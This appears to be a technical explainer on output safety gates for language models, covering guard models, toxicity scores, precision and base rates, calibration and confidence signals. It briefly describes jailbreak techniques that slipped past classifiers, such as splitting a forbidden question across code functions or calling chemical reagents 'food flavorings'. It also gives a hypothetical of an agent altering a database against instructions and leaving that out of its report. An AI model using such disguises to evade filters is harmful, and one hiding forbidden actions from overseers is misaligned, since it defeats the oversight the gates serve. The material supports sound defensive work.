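# Checking AI model responses before release: confidence, reasoning and toxicity signals in a safety gate

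## What a response gate does and how its mistakes are counted

A response gate checks a language model's answer before it reaches the user. The gate measures something about the answer or the model that produced it, and the application uses the result to decide whether to release the answer, hold it, replace it or send it to a person for review. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents use gates because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not always work, and models also state falsehoods and sometimes act against their instructions. Vendors and researchers use other names for much the same thing, such as output guardrail, content filter, monitor or safety classifier.

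Whatever the gate measures is its signal. The score above which the gate acts is its threshold.

### From prompt to screen

Suppose a parent asks a pharmacy's chat assistant how much ibuprofen a child can take. The application combines the question with its standing instructions, and perhaps some pages it has looked up, and passes the whole text to the model. The model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning model first writes out its working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, and then the answer. If the model runs as an agent, it may also call tools along the way, for instance to query a stock database, and read the results. The answer then appears on the parent's screen, either all at once or token by token as the model produces it.

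Foundry, Microsoft's platform for hosting models and agents, offers checks at four points: the user's input, the call an agent proposes to send to a tool, the content the tool returns, and the final output. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a defence framework for agents, includes a check on the final output because it is the last chance to block a bad response, even when an attack has already influenced the agent.

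How a gate scores a response and what it does with the score are separate choices. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) describes a guard model, a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The model outputs a probability, and the application decides whether to stop the response, replace the rest with something safe, or let it finish and send it for review. Some systems choose the action by severity. In the research agent of *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025), hate speech or actionable harm ends the process, while a privacy leak or some profanity sends the text back for revision before release.

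### Why checking the prompt is not enough

Checking only the prompt misses some harm, although it would be simpler because a gate could reject a bad request before the model wrote anything. Lenin and colleagues give the example of a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer becomes a synthesis route several paragraphs in. A role-play can drift, and a long conversation can escalate in steps that each look acceptable. An agent also reads web pages and documents that its user didn't write, and any of them may contain a planted instruction.

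Attackers deliberately exploit the gap. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attacks on the safeguards Anthropic built around its Claude models. In one kind, the user scatters a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and asks the model to piece it together and answer it. The prompt looks like code, and often the attack became detectable only after the model had begun to respond, because that is when the model puts the fragments together.

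A harmful prompt can also get a safe response. If a user asks for arson techniques, a refusal is safe, and so is an account of how fire investigators work. A gate that classified only the prompt would block both responses.

A gate sometimes needs to read the prompt as well as the response. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes attackers who got models to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so the output looked like cooking to anyone who hadn't read the request. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced their input check with a classifier that reads the response together with its prompt. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, had found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the older system over 695,000 queries, and they found 2 in the new one over 226,000. That is roughly half the rate, though the estimate is uncertain because it rests on only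 two vulnerabilities in the new system.

### Harmful, false, or against instructions

A gate may have to catch harmful content, false content, or signs that the model is deceiving someone or ignoring its instructions. A response can have one of these problems without the others, so a signal that detects one can be useless for another.

A response can be accurate and still harmful, such as correct instructions for making a nerve agent. It can also be false without containing any word that an abuse filter would flag, such as a confident, courteous answer that tells a parent to give ten times the right dose of ibuprofen. Whether a response counts as harmful also depends on the policy used. HaloGuard passes a rude response as safe if it doesn't help anyone cause harm, but a toxicity score, which estimates how abusive or offensive a text is, would penalize it.

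False or unsupported content stated as fact goes by the name of hallucination, and finding it takes different evidence. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, a study from Apple, treat the two as separate classification tasks. For safety, the classifier decides whether a prompt or a response is safe. For hallucination it gets the question, some retrieved documents and the answer, and must decide whether the documents support the answer. (This tests faithfulness to the documents. If the documents are wrong, a faithful answer will be wrong as well.)

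An agent might be told not to change a customer database, change it anyway, and then report on the finished job without mentioning the change. Every sentence of the report may be polite and correct. The evidence is in the agent's actions, its reasoning, or perhaps its internal state. OpenAI runs a monitor that looks for such evidence in GPT-6 Astra, one of its recent models. According to OpenAI, the monitor reviews the model's reasoning and actions asynchronously, so it does not delay each response, but it can stop a conversation. The company cautions that a flag means only that the agent's actions need review, and that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate work.

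### Four kinds of signal, and who can get them

| Signal | What the gate reads | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The answer, preferably with its prompt | Anyone who receives the answer |
| Token probabilities | How likely the model rated each token it wrote | Whoever runs the model, and customers where the provider returns them |
| Reasoning trace | The working the model writes before its answer | Whoever runs the model; customers usually get a summary at most |
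| Activations | The numbers the model computes internally for each token | Whoever runs the model |

Text is the broadest signal, because a gate can check it with any classifier, word list or second language model. Token probabilities are one way to estimate the model's confidence in its output. The reasoning trace may include a plan or a doubt that the answer leaves out.

Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model produces at every token and passes to the next layer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trains a small classifier, called a probe, to turn the activations from a layer near the middle of the model into a single score. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system can intervene instead of letting the model continue. The probe adds little computation because the model has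 already computed the activations, but the provider has to collect them while the model is running.

A customer who rents a model over the internet therefore lacks much of this information, and lacks more of it with the newest models. Activations stay on the provider's machines. Providers also withhold the raw reasoning trace and supply summaries instead, so a gate that reads them scores a paraphrase of the reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* offers only an optional summary, and Google supplies summaries of its Gemini models' raw thoughts. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought, that a different model writes the summary, and that recent Claude models provide even the summary only if the customer asks for it.

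Token probabilities are no longer always available to developers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the settings that return them whenever reasoning is on. Reasoning cannot be switched off on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so customers of those two models can't get token probabilities. Customers of GPT-6 Luna can still get them with reasoning off.

A customer who receives only text can still ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree, or ask it how sure it is. They can also run a second model of their own over the answer and read that model's probabilities and activations. These reflect how the second model reads the answer and aren't direct evidence about the state of the model that wrote it. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has access to all four signals.

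### Counting the mistakes

In a made-up example with round numbers, a service generates 1,000,000 responses a day, 100 of which are harmful. The base rate, the share of responses that are harmful before any check, is 0.01%. The service's gate catches 90 of the 100 harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

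Recall is the share of harmful responses that the gate catches, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags, here 9,999 out of 999,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful. Despite the high recall and low false positive rate, precision is only about 0.9% (90 out of 10,089), so a reviewer would read about 112 flagged responses for each harmful one.

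With π for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate, the general formula is

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

Recall is calculated only from harmful responses and the false positive rate only from harmless ones, so making harmful responses rarer does not by itself change either rate. It does lower precision. In HaloGuard's own results, the English guard has a recall of 80.5% and a false positive rate of 14.3% over its six test sets. The multilingual guard does better on both, at 92.5% and 6.1%, but its precision is lower, at 75.5% against 84.1%. This is mostly because about 17% of the responses in its test are harmful, compared with nearly half in the English ones.

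Overlooking this is known as the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors meant to predict a model's unethical actions, avoids it by computing precision at an assumed base rate of 8%. This is the rate of malicious user queries, which the benchmark uses as the closest available proxy for the rate of bad behaviour by models. The assumed rate strongly affects precision, and at 8% the gate in the running example would have a precision of 89%.

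*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines false alarm risk as the probability that a monitor raises an alarm on a safe response, and missed detection risk as the probability that it raises no alarm on an unsafe one. Changing the threshold so that the monitor raises alarms more readily increases the first risk and lowers the second. Under these definitions, a single alarm at any step counts as an alarm on the whole response. A gate that scores a response while the model is still writing it therefore has many chances to raise a false alarm on a long, harmless answer.

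Published results often summarize a gate's mistakes in one number, most commonly F1, the harmonic mean of precision *p* and recall *r*, or 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*). F1 is high only if both are high. It depends on the base rate, because precision does. The gate in the running example has an F1 of under 2%, while HaloGuard's English model averages 83.6% on six test sets where between 17% and 57% of responses are harmful. An average can also hide poor results on a single test set. On WildGuardTest, one of the six, the same model misses 30% of the harmful responses.

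AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random harmful response scores higher than a random acceptable one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The weakness is that the area includes thresholds nobody would use. Drawing straight lines from the running example's single point to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the plot gives an AUROC of about 0.945, which looks excellent even though precision is 0.9%.

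Recall at a fixed false positive rate is a better guide. The tester sets the threshold so that the gate flags no more than, say, 1% of acceptable responses, then reports the share of harmful responses it catches. One safety classifier that Chegini and colleagues tested averaged 76.9% recall at its default threshold but only 13.8% at a false positive rate of 1%.

### How low the false positive rate has to be

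Chegini and colleagues put the requirement for deployed classifiers at often below 1%. For a service like the assumed one, 1% is nowhere near enough. Here is the same gate with recall still at 90%:

| False positive rate | Acceptable responses flagged per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 47% |

For half of its flags to be right, the gate could flag only about one acceptable response in 11,000. Better recall would barely improve precision. A gate that caught all 100 harmful responses at a false positive rate of 1% would have a precision of 1.0% instead of 0.9%. Plain accuracy is misleading here because a gate that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate, compared with 99.0% for the gate in the example.

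Rates this low are realistic. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial where it ran without affecting users. At a million responses a day, that would be 500 flagged responses.

A published false positive rate may not match the rate in ordinary traffic. In this arithmetic, HaloGuard's 14.3% would mean about 143,000 wrongly flagged responses a day, but several of its test sets consist largely of safe answers to alarming-sounding questions, and most ordinary traffic is easier to judge. The base rate also varies by type of harm. For models' refusals, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies each category's failure rate by how often that category appears in real conversations, because a 1% failure rate means little exposure where a harm is rare and a lot where it is common. The same multiplication works for a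 gate's misses. Without an estimate of a category's base rate, a builder cannot tell how likely a flag in that category is to be correct.

The acceptable rate of wrong flags also depends on what a flag does. A rate of 1% may be acceptable if a flag only sends the response to a second, more careful check. If a flag blocks the response, that rate leaves 9,999 people a day without an answer to a reasonable request.

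## Scoring the text for toxicity and forbidden content

A safety gate can score a response using only its text. For years, the usual toxicity score came from Perspective API, a free online service run by Google subsidiary Jigsaw. Guard models now do much of that work, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day.

### Perspective API and its closure

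Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 to help publishers moderate comment sections. A publisher sent in a short text and got back a number between 0 and 1, which was the classifier's confidence that the text was toxic. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one "likely to make people leave a discussion", and offered further scores for attributes such as threats, insults and profanity. The toxicity score did not measure severity, so a text at 0.9 was not necessarily nastier than one at 0.6.

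Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) trace in *Bye Bye Perspective API* how Perspective API, a tool for scoring comments, became a standard measure of toxicity in language models. It was free, answered in about a tenth of a second and covered 18 languages. They found 241 papers that use or study it. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of these papers and to filter training text in 29. Two influential tests of language models, RealToxicityPrompts and HELM, relied on its scores.

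Jigsaw occasionally retrained its Perspective classifier without version numbers or a public list of changes. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts in 2023, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring with the newer version also changed the ranking of the 37 models in HELM's toxicity test. A gate with a fixed threshold would have become more lenient even if its operator had changed nothing. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which its documentation didn't mention, so a gate that sent it a long answer was checking only about the opening paragraph.

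Hartmann and colleagues argue from Perspective's history that a research field should build and govern its own measuring instruments. Jigsaw alone decided what toxicity meant, when the classifier changed and when the service would end. Outsiders could measure the classifier's biases but couldn't trace their causes, because Jigsaw had not documented who labelled the training data or how. Researchers also used Perspective to filter training text, label datasets and then grade the resulting models, so its earlier mistakes were counted as correct in the grading. The paper concedes that Perspective's faults are unusually visible because Jigsaw published more about it than competitors did about their own classifiers. Perspective also outperformed academic hate-speech classifiers on real-world data, though all of them did badly.

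The argument is about research, but a company with a safety gate has the same problem. Jigsaw offers no help with migration. Moving to another hosted service can recreate the dependence. For example, OpenAI's moderation service has an alias that always points to the latest model, so the model behind it may change. Detoxify, a popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open-weight models with clear version numbers for new projects. A company that keeps its own copy of such a model at least knows that the scores will change only when the company changes the model.

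### Why a toxicity score misses harm

A toxicity score would miss the courteous but wrong ibuprofen dose and a cheerful tip to free stuck toast from a plugged-in toaster with a metal fork, which could electrocute the reader. Good answers can also be scored as toxic. If someone asks what a slur shouted at them in the street means, the answer may score high because it has to quote the word. A plain clinical answer about a sexual health problem may score high too.

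Perspective makes errors in both directions. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it tended to flag people arguing against hate speech or using reclaimed slurs about themselves, while it missed hateful statements that take background knowledge to recognize. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Scores also varied by language. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97, and *Toxic Bias* (2023) found that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages.

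Replacing the old classifier with a language model doesn't necessarily fix this problem. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, asked a range of models to flag harmful content in the same test items. Two small general-purpose models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, flagged a sentence about how hard and freeing it was to come out to one's parents. A third, OLMo-2-7B, did not flag a slur-free statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

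A toxicity score is still useful to a company that mainly worries about its chatbot insulting customers. A gate that also has to catch dangerous advice needs a classifier that scores text on what it would help someone do.

### How a guard model reaches a label

A guard model applies a written policy to a conversation. In the simplest design it works like this:

1. The gate fills in a template with instructions, the policy or a list of forbidden categories, the user's prompt and the model's response.
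2. The guard reads the whole template and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next.
3. The gate keeps only the logits of the two possible labels, such as "unsafe" and "safe", and converts them into a probability.
4. The gate compares that probability with its threshold.

With *z*ᵤ for the logit of "unsafe" and *z*ₛ for the logit of "safe", the conversion is

P(unsafe) = exp(*z*ᵤ) / (exp(*z*ᵤ) + exp(*z*ₛ))

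Only the gap between the two logits matters. Equal logits give 0.5, and a lead of 2 for "unsafe" gives 0.88.

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard from the French company Mistral that follows this design closely. Its template contains an instruction about how strict to be, a yes-or-no question such as whether the response promotes physical violence, and the text to judge. The guard scores the text by comparing how likely "yes" and "no" are as answers, and by default flags any score above 0.5.

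Other guards write out more, such as Qwen3Guard from the Chinese company Alibaba, which has a version that writes a safety label, a harm category and whether the response refused the request. A gate that reads only the written label doesn't get the label's probability, so it can't adjust the threshold. Some guards score every token while the response is still being written, which affects when a gate can step in. Others write out their reasoning before they answer, which takes longer.

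### Whose policy the guard applies

Many guards learn one list of forbidden categories in training and apply it everywhere. Meta's Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard, an open guard from academic researchers, work this way. But Calvi and colleagues point out that text that is fine in a cybersecurity research tool may be harmful on a mental health platform. A guard with fixed categories labels the text the same way in both settings.

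In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen Team (2025) adds a third label, "controversial", to "safe" and "unsafe". It covers content that is harmful only in some contexts or under some policies. To find such cases, the team trained a lenient model and a strict one on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples, and labelled a text controversial when the two disagreed. Operators can choose to treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

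The choice of mode greatly affects scores on prompts. On Aegis, a test set with a strict policy, the 8-billion-parameter model has an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. (F1 scores from here on are percentages.) On OpenAI's more permissive moderation set, it gets 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The guard is the same in all four cases, which suggests that much of the apparent error is disagreement about the rules. The Qwen team found less disagreement over responses, though the two modes still score 70.5 and 64.2 on SafeRLHF, a set of question-and-answer pairs.

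Two modes still leave the operator with categories that someone else defined. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, Shieldstral and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5-Safety instead apply a policy that the operator writes. For example, a pharmacy could forbid dosing advice for infants and permit it for adults without training a new model.

Calvi and colleagues tested how well guards apply an unfamiliar policy. They defined 52 narrow categories of harm and had a language model write pairs of harmful texts, one fitting a category and the other fitting a neighbouring one. For example, a guard should label a text describing an assault as physical violence, but not a text describing a kidnapping. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 94.1, and the 3-billion-parameter Shieldstral had 91.3. On the kidnapping category alone, Llama Guard 4 scored 0 and gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.3.

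The low scores of fixed-category guards show that a deployer with unusual rules should not expect such a guard to follow those rules. About half the texts matched the question, so a guard that flagged everything would get an F1 of about 67, and several of these guards score near that on many categories. The scores are weak evidence of how the guards would perform on the policies they were trained for.

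Hartmann and colleagues warn that guards using a written policy let whoever writes it define harm, and that people track versions of these policies no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of its models. Rewording one sentence of a policy may change which responses pass, so a builder should save every version and rerun the tests after each edit.

### How well current guards score on responses

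Developers usually publish separate scores for prompts and responses, and only the response scores are relevant here. The English column below shows the average F1 over six test sets with 12,347 responses in all: HarmBench, SafeRLHF, BeaverTails, XSTest-Response, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardTest. The multilingual column comes from PolyGuardPrompts, which has 1,709 conversations in each of 17 languages.

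| Guard | Parameters | English average | XSTest-Response alone | 17 languages | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 billion | 83.6 | 85.4 | 83.1 (separate multilingual model) | Lenin and colleagues |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | 83.6 | 92.1 | 77.6 | Qwen team |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | 82.5 | 93.5 | 78.3* | Calvi and colleagues |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 81.4 | 94.7 | 63.5 | Qwen team |
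| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 80.9 | 93.8 | 80.0* | Calvi and colleagues |
| Nemotron-3.5-Safety | 4 billion | 80.2 | 86.9 | 75.3* | Calvi and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 68.9 | 88.9 | 53.4 | Qwen team |

\* On a slightly different sample, so only roughly comparable.

The developers of the top three guards ran the tests on their own products. HaloGuard's place in the ranking depends on SafeRLHF, where it scores 81.7 and Qwen3Guard scores 70.5. Without SafeRLHF, Shieldstral leads with an average of 86.6, Qwen3Guard has 86.2, and HaloGuard falls to 84.0, below WildGuard.

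HaloGuard's score is probably inflated for another reason. Lenin and colleagues designed its second round of training around an earlier version's mistakes, including those on these six test sets. They screened the new training data for copies and near-copies of test items, but the training still targeted the kinds of cases they then tested. They also chose the thresholds on the same sets, although choosing them on one half of each set and testing on the other lowered the average only slightly, to 83.3.

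No guard could score 100 on these sets, because some of the labels are wrong. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of their guard and attributed 19.4% at least partly to mislabelled test items and 18.1% to differences between the test's policy and their own. They judged by their own policy, so another team might count differently. Even so, a lead of a point or two on these averages is a poor reason to choose one guard over another. Testing the guards on a few hundred labelled responses from the service itself would be a better guide.

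Performance in other languages varies more. HaloGuard's multilingual model has an F1 of 87.1 in English and 85.5 across ten other European languages, but 73.9 in Thai and 64.2 in Hindi. In Hindi, it misses 22.2% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 12.8% of acceptable ones, compared with 4.6% and 4.7% in English. WildGuard's score drops from 74.5 in English to 44.4 in Arabic in the Qwen team's tests.

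Policy can also cause a large gap between languages. The Qwen team built its own Chinese test of politically sensitive content. Qwen3Guard's policy defines this category as the deliberate spread of false information about governments, history or public figures. Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter model scores 90.4 on the test's responses in strict mode, while the best guard from any other developer scores 46.5. A deployer elsewhere may not want a guard that flags the content this test labels unsafe.

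### Acceptable answers to alarming prompts

Most prompts in XSTest sound dangerous but are harmless. The response version contains 446 answers, 82.5% of them acceptable, so it shows whether a guard reacts to alarming words. HaloGuard wrongly flagged 5.4% of the acceptable answers (about 20) and missed about 5 harmful ones. Roughly one in five of its flags was therefore wrong.

PolyGuard-Qwen, a guard model trained for 17 languages, scores 81.9 on Aegis 2.0 but only 63.4 on XSTest-Response in the Qwen team's tests. A company that used it to block responses might stop many legitimate answers about medicine or computer security that nurses and security engineers need.

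Lenin and colleagues report that guards wrongly flagged ordinary responses containing "crack" in a passage about pastry, "coke" meaning the drink and "shoot" in advice on photography. When the team added safe examples by relabelling 19,033 borderline responses as safe, the false positive rate halved but recall fell by 17 percentage points, apparently because the guard had started to treat whole topics as safe. The team then paired every safe response with an unsafe one that answered the same prompt in similar words and differed only in its harmful content. Together with other changes, this reduced the false positive rate on XSTest-Response from 14.1% to 5.4%. It hardly helped on Aegis 2.0, where the guard still flags 27.0% of acceptable responses.

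### Why the guard should read the prompt as well

A check run only on the output can miss disguised content, and it can also miss a harmful answer that is short and ordinary. "Yes, that's fine, as long as you do it slowly" could be about stretching a sore muscle or about stopping a medicine that is dangerous to stop. A long set of steps may also leave out what the steps are for.

A guard that is given the prompt along with the response may base its score mostly on the prompt. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* by replacing responses with a single blank space, which is harmless after any prompt. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank an average 62.9% probability of being safe after safe prompts, but only 16.4% after unsafe ones. A gate built on such a guard would tend to flag good refusals, because refusals usually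 follow unsafe requests. A builder can test for this by comparing the guard's scores on matched pairs of responses to the same prompt.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tackle the problem by turning the guard's question around. An ordinary guard reads the conversation and predicts the label. Their LLaDA-Guard takes each label in turn, hides parts of the response and measures how well the model can restore the missing words if the label is true. The score is

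*s* = log P(response | prompt, unsafe) − log P(response | prompt, safe)

A positive score means that the "unsafe" label explains the response better than the "safe" label does. The prompt is background in both terms, so the score has to come from the words of the response. LLaDA-Guard had the best average F1 among the guards compared on seven held-out test sets, and its verdicts on responses depended less on the prompt. However, the model has to reconstruct each response at least twice, once per label.

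### Whether the probability can be taken literally

A guard that gives a response a 95% probability of being unsafe ought to be right about 95% of the time when it does so. This agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration. Researchers usually measure it by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

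ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

ECE is the expected calibration error, *n*ₘ is the number of predictions in bin *m* and *N* is the total. If every prediction fell into one bin with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 75%, the error would be 20%.

In 2024 Liu and colleagues measured nine guards on 12 datasets and found them overconfident. Most of the predictions they examined from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%, whether or not they were right. When the guards classified responses, their average calibration error ranged from 11.4% for the best guard to 28.0% for the worst. The error also depended on which model had written the responses. In a test that used attacks meant to bypass safety training, Llama Guard 3's error was 17.1% on responses from a Qwen model and 36.5% on those from Koala. Replacing the model behind a chatbot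 may therefore change how reliable the guard's probabilities are.

Later work shows some improvement. Lek and colleagues report a calibration error of 8.75% for LLaDA-Guard and 13.84% for Qwen3Guard, which suggests that predicting a single label still makes a guard overconfident. *ProbGuard* (2026) estimates risk from the main model's next-token probabilities before the response is complete. It is better calibrated than Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma on nearly all the datasets tested. Hu compared four older guards with six general-purpose models prompted to act as moderators. The guards' calibration error averaged 13% on data they had not trained on, against 20.5% for the general-purpose models. But good calibration did not ensure good recall. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of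 harm.

The standard fix is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant *T* before converting them into a probability. With *T* = 3, the lead of 2 gives a probability of 0.66 instead of 0.88. A builder picks the *T* that best fits a set of labelled examples.

The two studies that tried temperature scaling got very different results. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it lowered the average calibration error on responses by about three percentage points at most, and increased the error of the best-calibrated guard. In Hu's, it reduced the error of the general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The studies used different models, but the examples used to fit the temperature, *T*, probably explain part of the gap. Hu fitted *T* on one half of his test items and measured the error on the other half, while Liu and colleagues fitted it on XSTest and applied it to other datasets.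 A builder should therefore fit *T* on labelled responses from the service the gate will protect.

Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores. If a gate relies on one guard and sets its threshold to produce a chosen false positive rate, it flags the same responses with or without scaling. Scaling matters when someone reads the score as a probability or weighs it against another signal.

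In deciding what to send to a human reviewer, how well a model's confidence scores rank the items matters more than how well the scores are calibrated. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error of the five models that Hu ranked, 12.7%, yet it missed 54% of harmful items. When a reviewer took over the half of the items with the lowest confidence scores, the model still got 24.7% of the remainder wrong. Gemma-2-9B had a higher calibration error, 16.8%, but its confidence scores were better at identifying its mistakes, and the same procedure cut its error rate from 17.3% to 8.4%.

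## Measuring the model's confidence in its answer

A guard model's probability measures the guard's confidence in its label. A gate can also measure the answering model's confidence in its answer, using token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, or by asking the model. Researchers developed these measures mainly to detect false answers, and the better ones work moderately well on short factual questions. They are much less useful for detecting harmful answers.

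### Token probabilities and entropy

At each step a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software running the model picks one. The simplest confidence score is the average logarithm of the picked tokens' probabilities. For a prompt *x* and an answer made of *T* tokens, where *y*ₜ is the token at step *t*,

average log-probability = (1/*T*) Σ log P(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

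If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, their natural logarithms are −0.11, −0.69 and −0.22, and the score is the average, −0.34. The score would be 0 if every token had a probability of 1, and it falls as the model becomes less sure. Many papers report it as perplexity, which is exp(−average), or 1.41 here.

Without the division by *T*, the formula gives the log-probability of the whole answer. This falls with every extra token, so long answers look doubtful just because they are long. Averaging corrects for length but hides doubt about individual tokens. In a 40-token answer where 39 tokens have a probability of 0.95 and the one that gives the dose has 0.2, the average is still about 0.91 per token.

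Token entropy uses the probabilities of all the tokens the model could have picked:

*H*ₜ = −Σ P(*v*) log P(*v*)

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, and P(*v*) is its probability at step *t*. A gate usually averages *H*ₜ over the answer. Suppose the picked token has a probability of 0.5. If one other token has the remaining 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If 100 other tokens share the remaining 0.5 equally, it is 3.0 nats. The picked token's log-probability is the same in both cases.

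Both scores can understate a model's confidence when the same answer can be worded in several ways. A model that is certain of the capital of France may still divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris".

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, got around the wording problem by calculating entropy over meanings. The gate asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how the software picks tokens. A second model then compares the answers, and puts two of them in the same group if each one implies the other. With *N* answers in total and *n*ₖ in group *k*,

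semantic entropy = −Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) log(*n*ₖ / *N*)

Suppose a parent asks the pharmacy's assistant how long to wait between two doses, and the assistant answers ten times. Grouping the answers by meaning gives seven for six hours, two for four hours and one for twelve. The groups contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the semantic entropy is about 0.80 nats. If all ten answers had different meanings, it would be 2.30, the maximum for ten answers.

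Semantic entropy is 0 when ten answers have the same meaning, even if all ten are false. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit and aim to detect only what they call confabulations, which are false claims that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. A model will usually repeat a misconception it learned in training every time, so semantic entropy cannot detect it.

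This formula needs only the text of the answers. The original version also weights each answer by its probability, but the two versions performed about equally well.

The method's accuracy depends heavily on how the second model groups the answers. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a broadcaster's digital service was launched. Some answers gave the full date and others only the year, so the method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. If the randomness is set too low, the samples agree even when the model is uncertain, and the method can miss wrong answers.

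Semantic entropy is also a property of the question, not of any single answer. In the dosing example, it is 0.80 whether the parent is about to see one of the seven matching answers or the one that matches no other. A gate that has to decide about one answer can instead use the share of samples that agree with it, which is 0.7 for the first and 0.1 for the second.

Long answers take more work, since two paragraphs may agree on some points and differ on others. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The researchers then averaged the semantic entropy over the questions. This method detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true, but a gate that did this for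 every sentence would make many model calls for one response.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The third approach uses the model's stated confidence. A gate can ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 along with its answer, or show the model its answer afterwards and ask how likely it is to be correct. It can also look for words such as "probably" in the answer.

A related method, P(True), involves asking the model whether its answer is true and measuring the probability it assigns to the token "True". This requires an extra question and access to token probabilities.

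### What the measures cost and who can still use them

| Measure | What the gate needs | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability or token entropy | Token probabilities | Almost none, since the model has already computed them |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers and a model to compare them | Often ten more answers, plus the comparisons |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few more tokens, or one extra question |

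For the service with a million responses a day, taking ten samples for each would mean generating ten million extra answers a day. The samples can run at the same time, so the delay can grow much less than the amount of computing. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, sampled most of their models 20 times per question, and the average wait when the models answered without outside documents rose only from 42.0 to 46.8 seconds.

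Token probabilities are the cheapest signal in the table, but customers of the large providers are losing access to them. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer had to switch reasoning off to get them from those two models. Google engineer Dong (2025) announced them for Gemini on the company's Vertex AI platform in July 2025, in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. But in August 2026 the developer J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not return them on either of Google's developer platforms, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. Another forum thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, describes requests that had worked until the day of the post and then returned an error.

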